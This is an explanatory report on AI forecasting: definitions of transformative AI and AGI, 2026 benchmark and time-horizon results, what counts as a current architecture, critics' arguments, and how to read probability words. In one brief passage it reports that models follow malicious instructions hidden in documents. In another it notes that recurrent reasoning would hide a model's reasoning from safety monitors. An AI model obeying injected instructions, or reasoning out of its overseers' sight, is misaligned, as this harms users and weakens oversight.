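# How likely researchers think it is that current AI architectures will lead to transformative AI

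## What the terms mean and where AI stands in late 2026

The leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers then refine with further training. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how capable these systems can become. In particular, they disagree about whether successors of today's LLMs will do most of the work that people now do, or whether someone must first invent a different kind of system.

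People building AI systems are also unsure. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the design of a possible human-level system is now "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They add that the current kind of progress may equally reach its limits by the end of the decade. Comparing such views requires knowing which system, event and kind of probability each person has in mind.

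### How today's systems work

Most LLMs are transformers, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces. For each piece, it computes how much weight to give every earlier piece, a step called attention, and it uses the result to assign a probability to each possible next piece.

In pre-training, developers have the network predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions they adjust its internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's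 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success is vague or slow to show.

Reasoning at run time means that the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes pages of them, before it answers. This takes extra computation while the model is in use and does not change the network.

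Agent scaffolding, also called a harness, is ordinary software around the model that feeds it information, lets it use tools and keeps track of what it has done. The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second run of the same model in which the software kept the reasoning and condensed older material. The model scored 38.3% on that run, against 7.8% with the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Researchers disagree about whether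 additions like these belong to the current architecture or already depart from it.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a short version, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then a longer one, because the short version leaves so much to judgement. Under the longer version any one of three things is enough:

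- AI that could do, without human help, everything scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size;
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of all wages;
- a technology that consists of AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

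None of these requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, even if it remained poor at much else. Karnofsky wanted the term to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" because he thought there were many possible routes to a transformation, some of which did not require a machine to reproduce most of what a human brain does.

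The word "comparable" makes the definition unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that Karnofsky's examples do not settle what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Three years after the term appeared, Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across Open Philanthropy's short definition understandably misunderstood it. Two researchers who agree about what future systems will be able to do can therefore give different probabilities for transformative AI, because they picture changes of different sizes.

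### Two definitions of AGI

Most surveys ask not about transformative AI but about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. That definition is too vague for a forecast, so each survey uses its own wording, and the wordings differ more than one might expect.

A February 2026 survey of AI safety specialists defined AGI as any system, or collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. A role counts as automatable once someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer has bought them.

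Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, and leaves physical work out. AGI there means a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, a person better at the job than nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same article words it differently again, as better than the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

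The professional standard could be met years before the 90%-of-roles standard, mainly because only the 90% standard requires robots. Builders, hairdressers, waiters and similar workers hold more than a tenth of all jobs, so no system could reach 90% of roles without machines that work in the physical world. An AI that outdid nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer could meet the professional standard without a body. One respondent to the February survey said the answer would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. The professional standard also has an easier cost limit, since it allows five times the human wage while the 90% standard requires the AI to cost less than a human.

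The order is not guaranteed, though. The professional standard requires a product on sale and covers every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI can't do could delay it, while the 90%-of-roles standard can be met with a tenth of roles left out. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is first built.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said the model likely marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test built from professional work tasks (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*), so it is unclear whether the model meets the company's own definition. Forecasters who put AGI decades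 away may be using a stricter definition than OpenAI's.

### Credences, medians and percentiles

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1. Suppose Maria has hired a builder to put in a kitchen, and her credence that he will finish by Christmas is 0.8. She puts the chance at 0.95 if the worktop arrives on time and at 0.2 if it is late. These are conditional credences, meaning credences in one claim on the assumption that another is true. She also thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the worktop arrives on time, which makes her credences consistent, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

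Maria's median date is 1 December, which means she thinks there is a 50% chance that the builder will have finished by then. She gives him a 25% chance of finishing by 20 November, her 25th percentile, and a 75% chance of finishing by 20 December, her 75th percentile. The month between those two dates measures how unsure she is. A neighbour with a less reliable builder could have the same median, but a 25th percentile in October and a 75th in March.

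If Maria says "1 December, assuming he finishes at all", she is giving a conditional median. Her builder might go bankrupt before finishing, so the date by which she thinks there is a 50% chance the work will be done must be somewhat later. AGI forecasts often take this form. The median expert on the Forecasting Research panel gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone with exactly those beliefs would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, because they also think there is a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century.

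### What AI systems can do in November 2026

Claims about what LLMs cannot do have quickly become outdated. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a mid-November ranking based on many benchmarks, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Writing from the first half of 2026, or even from July, describes considerably weaker models.

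ARC-AGI-3 shows the speed of the change. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game with no instructions. People with no preparation had already solved all 135 environments. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark penalizes trial and error by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%.

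| 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own settings |

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the commentator Alberto called the 7.8% scandalously low compared with human players but scandalously high compared with earlier models. Alberto also noted that the trend would exhaust the benchmark by the end of the year, which happened in about two months. The safer September figure for comparisons over time is 62.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives for the Standard harness. How general the gains are is also in some doubt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that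 Claude Opus 5 improved far less on a private set of similar puzzles, and that it did worse than its predecessor on one game with an unusual combination of rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems. Genewein and colleagues list other results from AI systems, including a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel.

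Another common measure is the task horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very rough. METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence to set an upper bound.

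METR has since added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Their judgement is weaker: when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

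Time horizons are shorter at 80% success than at 50%, and shorter still on everyday work. Forecasting Research gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at what staff at AI companies ask of their models, and finds 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

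OpenAI published its own account of such work on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that between March and October the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks its researchers give the agents. Working on their own, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

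METR also spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of its own use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the estimate.

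## What counts as a current architecture

Leading AI systems in 2026 combine a transformer with reinforcement learning, written reasoning and a software harness. Some researchers may call this whole combination the current architecture, while others may count only the transformer and see the rest as repairs. Two researchers who expect the same future can therefore give very different probabilities that the current architecture will lead to transformative AI.

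### Five readings, from narrow to broad

Each reading in the table allows everything the one above it does, and something more. The credences are the probabilities that an imaginary researcher, Priya, gives to a system of each kind being transformative AI by 2050.

| Reading | What it allows | Priya's credence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen transformer | A text-predicting transformer like today's, only larger, whose internal numbers (its weights) stay fixed after training | 0.05 |
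| LLM agent | Also reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools | 0.40 |
| Extended LLM | Also learning after release, lasting memory, or recurrence (feeding the network's internal results back into it) | 0.65 |
| Deep learning | Any many-layered network that learns through small corrections to its weights | 0.80 |
| Neural networks | Any network of simple connected units, including close imitations of brain cells | 0.85 |

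Priya's probabilities must stay the same or rise as the reading broadens. A frozen transformer that became transformative AI would also count as an LLM agent, because the broader reading permits tools without requiring them. For a narrow reading N and a broader reading B, P(B) = P(N) + P(B but not N), and the last term cannot be negative. The rise from 0.40 to 0.65 means Priya sees a 25% chance that an extended LLM becomes transformative AI by 2050 but no LLM agent does. The 0.15 that remains at the broadest reading covers futures with no transformative AI by 2050 and futures where it arrives without neural networks.

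Priya could honestly tell one journalist 5% and another 65% if they meant different things by "current architecture". But she could not consistently give 40% for LLM agents and 30% for extended LLMs, because the second reading is broader and includes the first. This mistake is easy to make because "an LLM with continual learning" sounds like one particular machine, and a specific description is less likely to be met than a vague one. A lower number would be fine if the question required continual learning, but the reading would then no longer be broader. A question about "scaling current approaches", such as the one in a survey by AAAI, a society of AI researchers, leaves each respondent to pick a reading.

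### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as pre-training a large transformer on human data, then fine-tuning it in several stages, after which its weights are frozen. They also include what the model uses at run time: written reasoning, tools, and retrieval, which finds documents and adds them to the model's input. This is roughly an LLM agent. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this paradigm is not enough for human-level AGI.

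They cite no survey for that consensus. They define AGI fairly modestly, as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, so their claim is that today's systems, including ones that prove new theorems, lack the breadth of an ordinary adult. OpenAI presumably disagrees, given its claims about GPT-6 Astra.

Genewein and colleagues think current AI still needs much longer context, working memory, continual learning, and training that makes models reliable decision-makers in interactive settings. They expect AGI to require some of these, but call them evolutions of the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures, such as analog computing and networks whose units fire in brief pulses, as brain cells do. In the table's terms, they draw the line between the extended LLM and the rest of deep learning. Their report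 can therefore support both "the current architecture is not enough" and "the current paradigm may be enough", so quoting only one is misleading.

They count an idea as an evolution if a very large research community is already working on it with the biggest models. This test measures where researchers spend their time, and is a poor guide to how different the resulting machine would be. Their discussion of evolutions includes Mamba, a design that drops the transformer's attention step. They list explicit world models among the paradigm shifts, but a few paragraphs later they treat robust internal world models as an ordinary research direction. An idea they class as a paradigm shift would presumably become an evolution if a large company took it up, even if its design stayed the same.

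Genewein and colleagues also accept that some faults may need major changes to fix. Models state falsehoods confidently, partly because training text carries no labels showing how uncertain each statement is. They follow malicious instructions hidden in documents. They can also go wrong when they learn to act from records of someone else's actions. These faults have all become less severe in newer models, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that will continue.

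### Alexander's family tree

The blogger Scott Alexander sets no cutoff for what counts as a current architecture. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he arranges the main discoveries behind LLMs like the ancestors of a species: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning in 2024. Two chatbots share a very recent ancestor, and Alexander asks how far back today's LLMs and the first AGI share one.

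Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. He argues that it will probably use deep learning too, since that is a reasonable way to get the brain's kind of learning onto a computer. The brain is good evidence that some network of connected units would be enough, but weaker evidence for deep learning, since nobody has shown that the brain learns in the same way. Alexander grants that the match is inexact.

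The tree shows how much the critics of LLMs accept. Alexander places Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics, as disagreeing at 2017, because LeCun thinks the first AGI may well be a deep learning system, just not an LLM. Another critic, Gary Marcus, expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which a family tree represents badly because a hybrid has two parents. The tree also puts the transformer and the LLM at a single point, though an LLM doesn't have to use a transformer.

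Distance on the tree also doesn't measure how hard an architecture is to find. Researchers might find a distant relative of today's LLMs next year but take decades to find a close one. Alexander converts the distance into an estimated waiting time, which requires a further assumption about how often big discoveries happen.

### World models and built-in rules

LeCun, who pioneered the networks that recognize images, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds alternatives to LLMs. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he lists what a system needs: models of the world learned from the senses, lasting memory, planning at several levels of detail, reasoning, and safety built into the design instead of added by fine-tuning. The world model matters most to his argument. It predicts the state of the world after a given action, so a system can test sequences of actions in the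 model and carry out the one with the best predicted result.

In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that LLMs cannot do this because they produce one token (a short piece of text) after another without searching for an answer. He considers written reasoning a very inefficient workaround. Gamble's firm invests in AMI Labs, so the interview is friendly. He says that predicting every pixel of a video fails because much of what happens is unpredictable. For example, a person can see that a pen balanced on a hand will fall, but not in which direction. His own design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, first turns the scene into a summary that leaves out such details and then predicts how the summary will change.

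LeCun also argues from the quantity of data children see that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Two million fibres run from the eyes to the brain, each carrying about a byte a second, so the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That is about as much data as all the text used to pre-train a modern LLM.

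The byte count is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of those bytes are redundant, because one second of vision looks much like the next, and people blind from birth receive none of them yet reason as well as anyone. But they still touch and move things, so acting in the world could still be essential.

The steep rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is a more serious problem for LeCun. GPT-6 Astra did well on the benchmark's unfamiliar games, which require a model to work out what each action does. That result is hard to reconcile with his statement that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Still, small puzzle games are closer to coding and mathematics, where he accepts that LLMs work well, than to a factory floor. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) also quotes him as saying that LLMs are essentially useless on signals such as video or industrial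 sensor data, which puzzle scores don't test.

There is also a theoretical reply. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that combines a planner with a perfect predictor, which serves as its world model. Pre-training on a huge range of text could count as a rough approximation of the predictor, and reinforcement learning or a harness might supply the planning. They take this as some reason to think that the current paradigm, with continual learning and better world models added, faces no fundamental theoretical obstacle, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. AIXI itself cannot be computed, and a proof that it is ideal does not show how much data or computing power a useful approximation would need. LeCun's complaint is largely about those requirements.

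Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also thinks LLMs lack world models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). LeCun wants a system to learn its world model from sensory data. Marcus instead wants people to program in some of the rules, according to Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025). For instance, a developer might program in the rule that an object cannot be in two places at once, rather than hoping the network infers it. An essay that Simanaitis (2025) quotes calls this approach neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods that use explicit logic, algebra and computer code.

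At a conference in 2026, Marcus argued that pure LLMs will not reach AGI and that AI companies have quietly begun to adopt symbolic methods, as in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code (Antithesis, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*). The second claim weakens his case against the companies as much as it strengthens it. If ordinary code around a model counts as symbolic AI, every LLM agent is already a hybrid, and his argument applies only to the frozen transformer, which few people now defend as a route to AGI.

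Researchers still dispute whether people must build knowledge about the world into AI systems. The history of AI is mostly evidence that they don't have to. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computing power have consistently beaten methods built on human rules of thumb. They add that brute force alone fails on almost every realistic problem, and that progress has come from better starting assumptions and shortcuts. That lends some support to Marcus's view, though a good starting assumption can be much less specific than a rule about objects.

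### Learning after training

Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most LLMs lack this ability. If a user spends an hour explaining how an office works, the model will start the next conversation without that information unless the software has saved a note.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in 2025, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, apparently agrees too. *OpenAI Will Never Build AGI*, a polemical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as calling today's LLMs "cognitively lacking" for this reason. This two-word secondhand quote is weak evidence of his view, and it does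 not show whether he thinks the fix would be a small addition or a new design.

People at Anthropic have responded that continual learning is an easier problem than it looks. The publication Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he has some evidence for this, and the researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. Late in the year, Genewein and colleagues still list continual learning among the clear limitations of today's models.

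The most detailed case against LLMs here comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that would learn as the brain does. In the discussion under his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from an LLM's training text, then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Its weights stay the same as it reads, so it is no better prepared to understand a sentence the second time than the first. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and a sentence about eigenvectors that meant nothing to her in the first week would make sense later.

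Byrnes's reason is that information in a transformer moves up through a fixed stack of layers and never back down. What layer 7 computes about the 12th token can influence layer 8 at the 72nd token but never layer 4. A model without the concept of a matrix would have to build it in the lower layers, then matrix multiplication on top of that, then eigenvectors higher still, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers.

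One reply is that the model can write down its conclusions and read them back in at its bottom layer, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of up to about T × L steps. It might learn to write explanations that its lower layers can use quickly, and the stored results of reading them could then serve the same purpose as changes to its weights. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, which the model must still understand in a single pass. The two sides disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass. Byrnes's opponent admits that current models are bad at writing such explanations and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach them to do it.

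Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes points to indirect evidence: companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, LLMs struggle with unusual private software, and mathematicians had not seen LLMs produce useful new concepts. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came after he wrote this, but a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. Genewein and colleagues similarly think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity.

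Byrnes also proposed a much cheaper test of whether a model with fixed weights can learn how to learn. Researchers would train the model to imitate a game-playing program that is still improving, using a record that ends before the program reaches its best, and see whether the model keeps improving past that point. One commenter offered a published graph as proof that this works, then conceded he had misread it.

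Another option is to let the weights change. In February 2026, the company Sakana published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the LLM, with no long training run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses research on changing weights to argue that continual learning may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes does not accept Sakana's method as real continual learning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quotes him as believing that no change to the later stages of LLM training could produce real continual learning, and points out that he does not argue for this in the post.

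Even if Byrnes is right about nearly everything, automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra. For transformative AI, this is the most important reply to his argument. Models already learn the concepts of statistics, machine learning and software engineering in training, and many improvements to AI may need only those. If so, an LLM agent could do most of an AI company's work even if it could not have invented linear algebra.

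### Hard cases

In 2022 an LLM was a network that predicted text, perhaps with some fine-tuning on human ratings, and answered at once. Today's reasoning models differ enough that Alexander's tree has a separate entry for the change. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pre-training, or more. Someone who said in 2022 that LLMs would never solve long mathematical problems can now say that solving them took something new, while an opponent can say that a transformer did it by predicting tokens. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus treats reasoning models as attempts to rescue LLMs from their inherent limits, which places the new part outside the LLM. Byrnes, who also doubts that LLMs will lead to transformative AI but is less sure than Marcus, counts reinforcement learning as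 part of what "LLM" now means. But when a reader asked whether his post covered models trained that way, he conceded that he had been jumping between different claims.

Specifying a date would mostly settle what counts as a current architecture. "The design of the leading systems in November 2026, with the following changes allowed" is clumsy, but its meaning doesn't change over time. Without a date, supporters can widen the meaning of "LLM" to include each new success and critics can narrow it to exclude that success, so no result will ever count against either of them.

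It is harder to say whether a model with recurrence would count as a current architecture. When a model reasons in text, each step passes through the choice of a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. A commenter under Byrnes's post asked what would happen if the first layer could read the last layer's result for the previous token. The model could then reason over many steps without putting them into words, and Byrnes's limit on the number of steps would largely disappear.

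This change adds only one arrow to a diagram of the architecture, and Genewein and colleagues count forms of recurrence among the evolutions. But transformers became cheap to train at scale because a computer can process all the tokens of a document at once. If each token needs the finished result of the one before, the computer has to process them in order, which raises the cost of training. For someone forecasting dates, the change is small only if engineers find a way around that cost. For someone who checks a model's safety by reading its written reasoning, the change is large even if they do, because the reasoning is no longer written out. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar point about safety research that assumes frozen weights. A forecaster and a safety researcher may therefore reasonably differ on what counts as a current architecture.

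Finally, an LLM might invent a successor that is not an LLM. Genewein and colleagues note that even systems short of AGI may speed up the search for a new paradigm. LeCun's concession about coding and mathematics is relevant because they make up much of AI research. Byrnes is doubtful because he thinks LLMs are good at using concepts from their training data and bad at inventing new ones. People supplied the central pre-training ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which fits his view, though the division of credit was less clear for GPT-6.2 Astra.

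If an LLM invented such a successor, the current architecture would have led to transformative AI without, it seems, becoming it. But Karnofsky's definition includes an AI that develops some other transformative technology without human help. If the successor counts as another technology, an LLM that developed it alone would itself be transformative AI, but one that helped a human team develop it would not, even if the team needed its help. Priya, who gave LLM agents 0.40, might give 0.60 to the claim that by 2050 an LLM agent will either become transformative AI or play an essential part in inventing it. Either number could be reported as her credence that current architectures will "lead to" transformative AI.

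## Saying it could happen and saying it is likely

A possibility claim is a statement that something could happen, or that nobody can rule it out, without giving a probability. A likelihood claim is a statement of how probable it is, in numbers or in words such as "likely". People often confuse the two, partly because "could" can express either. For example, Priya, the imaginary researcher, has a credence of 0.40 that an LLM agent will be transformative AI by 2050. If she tells a journalist only that this "could" happen, she is being truthful, but a colleague whose credence is 0.02 or 0.90 can truthfully say the same.

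### Four meanings of "could"

| What "this architecture could become transformative AI" may mean | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in principle forbids it | A similar system that already works, or a theoretical argument that the design is powerful enough | A proof that the design cannot do something necessary |
| For all the speaker knows, it may happen | A gap in the speaker's knowledge | Any information that lets the speaker exclude it |
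| Its probability is too high to ignore | A rough probability, plus estimates of the stakes and the cost of precautions | A much lower probability, lower stakes, or precautions that cost too much |
| It is likely | Evidence that it is more probable than not | Evidence that brings its probability below one half |

A claim about what is possible in principle includes no date or budget. The example of the human brain does not show that a company can build a generally intelligent network by 2040. Byrnes tries to refute the in-principle claim by arguing that a model with fixed weights would run out of layers.

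"For all I know, it may happen" is partly a claim about what the speaker knows. Someone who has never read about LLMs can say it truthfully, and may have to stop saying it after learning more. It also doesn't imply that the thing is possible in principle. A student who hasn't checked whether 8,051 is prime can truthfully say that it could be, even though it equals 83 × 97 and so cannot be prime. Conversely, an engineer may know that no law of physics forbids a ten-kilometre tower, but also that nobody will finish one by next year.

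Ordinary grammar obscures this difference. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that verbs such as "believe" need a person as their subject, while "can" and "could" present an expectation as if it came from the outside world. "AGI could arrive by 2030" therefore sounds like a fact about AI, even when the speaker means only that they don't know enough to rule it out.

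Whether a probability is too high to ignore depends on the stakes. Suppose a flood would cost a town £50 million, and a £1 million wall would prevent all of the damage. If the town cares only about its average losses, the wall is worth building when the chance of a flood during its lifetime is above 1/50, or 2%. A 5% chance of a flood is then too high to ignore, though a 5% chance of rain rarely justifies hiring a tent for a picnic. Two people who both give transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by some date can still disagree about whether it "could" arrive in this sense, because they disagree about how much harm it would do or how much a precaution would help.

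Priya's statement about LLM agents is true in the first three senses, provided she thinks the stakes are high, but false in the fourth. The same statement about an extended LLM, to which she assigns a probability of 0.65, is true in all four.

### Three bad inferences

A common argument treats a possible event as a likely one:

1. Nobody has found an obstacle that would stop current architectures from becoming transformative AI.
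2. If nobody has found an obstacle to something, it is likely to happen.
3. So current architectures are likely to become transformative AI.

The second premise, which people rarely state, is false. Nobody has found an obstacle to LLMs stalling in 2028 either, so the premise would also imply that they are likely to stall then. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent compares this to a race with ten horses, any of which could win, including the one with three legs. Ten horses cannot each be more likely than not to win. A better premise would give a positive reason to expect success, such as a long trend in what models can do and grounds to expect it to continue for long enough.

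Sceptics make a different mistake when they treat an unlikely event as negligible. They argue that governments need not prepare for transformative AI by 2030 if it has, say, a 10% chance. This assumes that governments can leave unlikely events out of their plans, which is wrong for the same reason that the town should build its wall. Kent admitted in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his own vocabulary encouraged this mistake, because calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound much less significant than it is. Some probabilities are negligible, and the town would be right not to build if the chance of a flood were 0.1%. The sceptics' argument becomes sound once they defend a threshold for negligible probabilities and show that the probability of transformative AI falls below it.

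The third mistake is to treat something unproven as impossible. For example, a critic might argue that LLMs cannot invent a useful new mathematical concept because none has done so yet. In March 2026, the same reasoning would have led a critic to conclude from the first ARC-AGI-3 scores that no LLM would ever do well on the test, but GPT-6 Astra did six months later.

The absence of a success can still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how probable a success would have been by now if LLMs were capable of it. Suppose Priya starts with a credence of 0.5 that they are. If capable LLMs would have had only a 10% chance of inventing such a concept by now, then the fact that none has done so lowers her credence to

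(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47.

If they would have had an 80% chance, her credence falls to about 0.17. The critic needs to argue for a figure near 80%, and "it has never happened" is not an argument for that.

### How people read the words

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that their odds ranged from about 20% to 80%.

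Kent then proposed fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30%, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 points. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. He accepted "could" as a synonym, but noted that analysts also used it for a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop such a radar". That use is also common in writing about AI. "This company could automate its own research" may describe what the company is able to do or what it may end up doing.

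Some of Kent's colleagues objected that his definitions gave language a false precision, and he never got the definitions into the official reports. The objection has some merit for AI, where the evidence is thin. But a forecaster can show that a number is rough by giving a range, such as 20–50%, and a listener still learns more from the range than from "serious possibility".

In another CIA article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked a larger group, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, what percentage they attached to various expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of a group chose a figure within 10 points of the most common answer. Analysts reached a consensus on "likely", with 83% of them within 10 points of the most common answer, 70%. They did not reach one on "could", for which the most common answer was 50% and only 60% of analysts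 were within 10 points of it. They also fell short on "expect", with 64% of analysts within 10 points of the most common answer, 80%, and on "serious possibility", which had the least agreement of the four, with 49% of analysts within 10 points of its most common answer.

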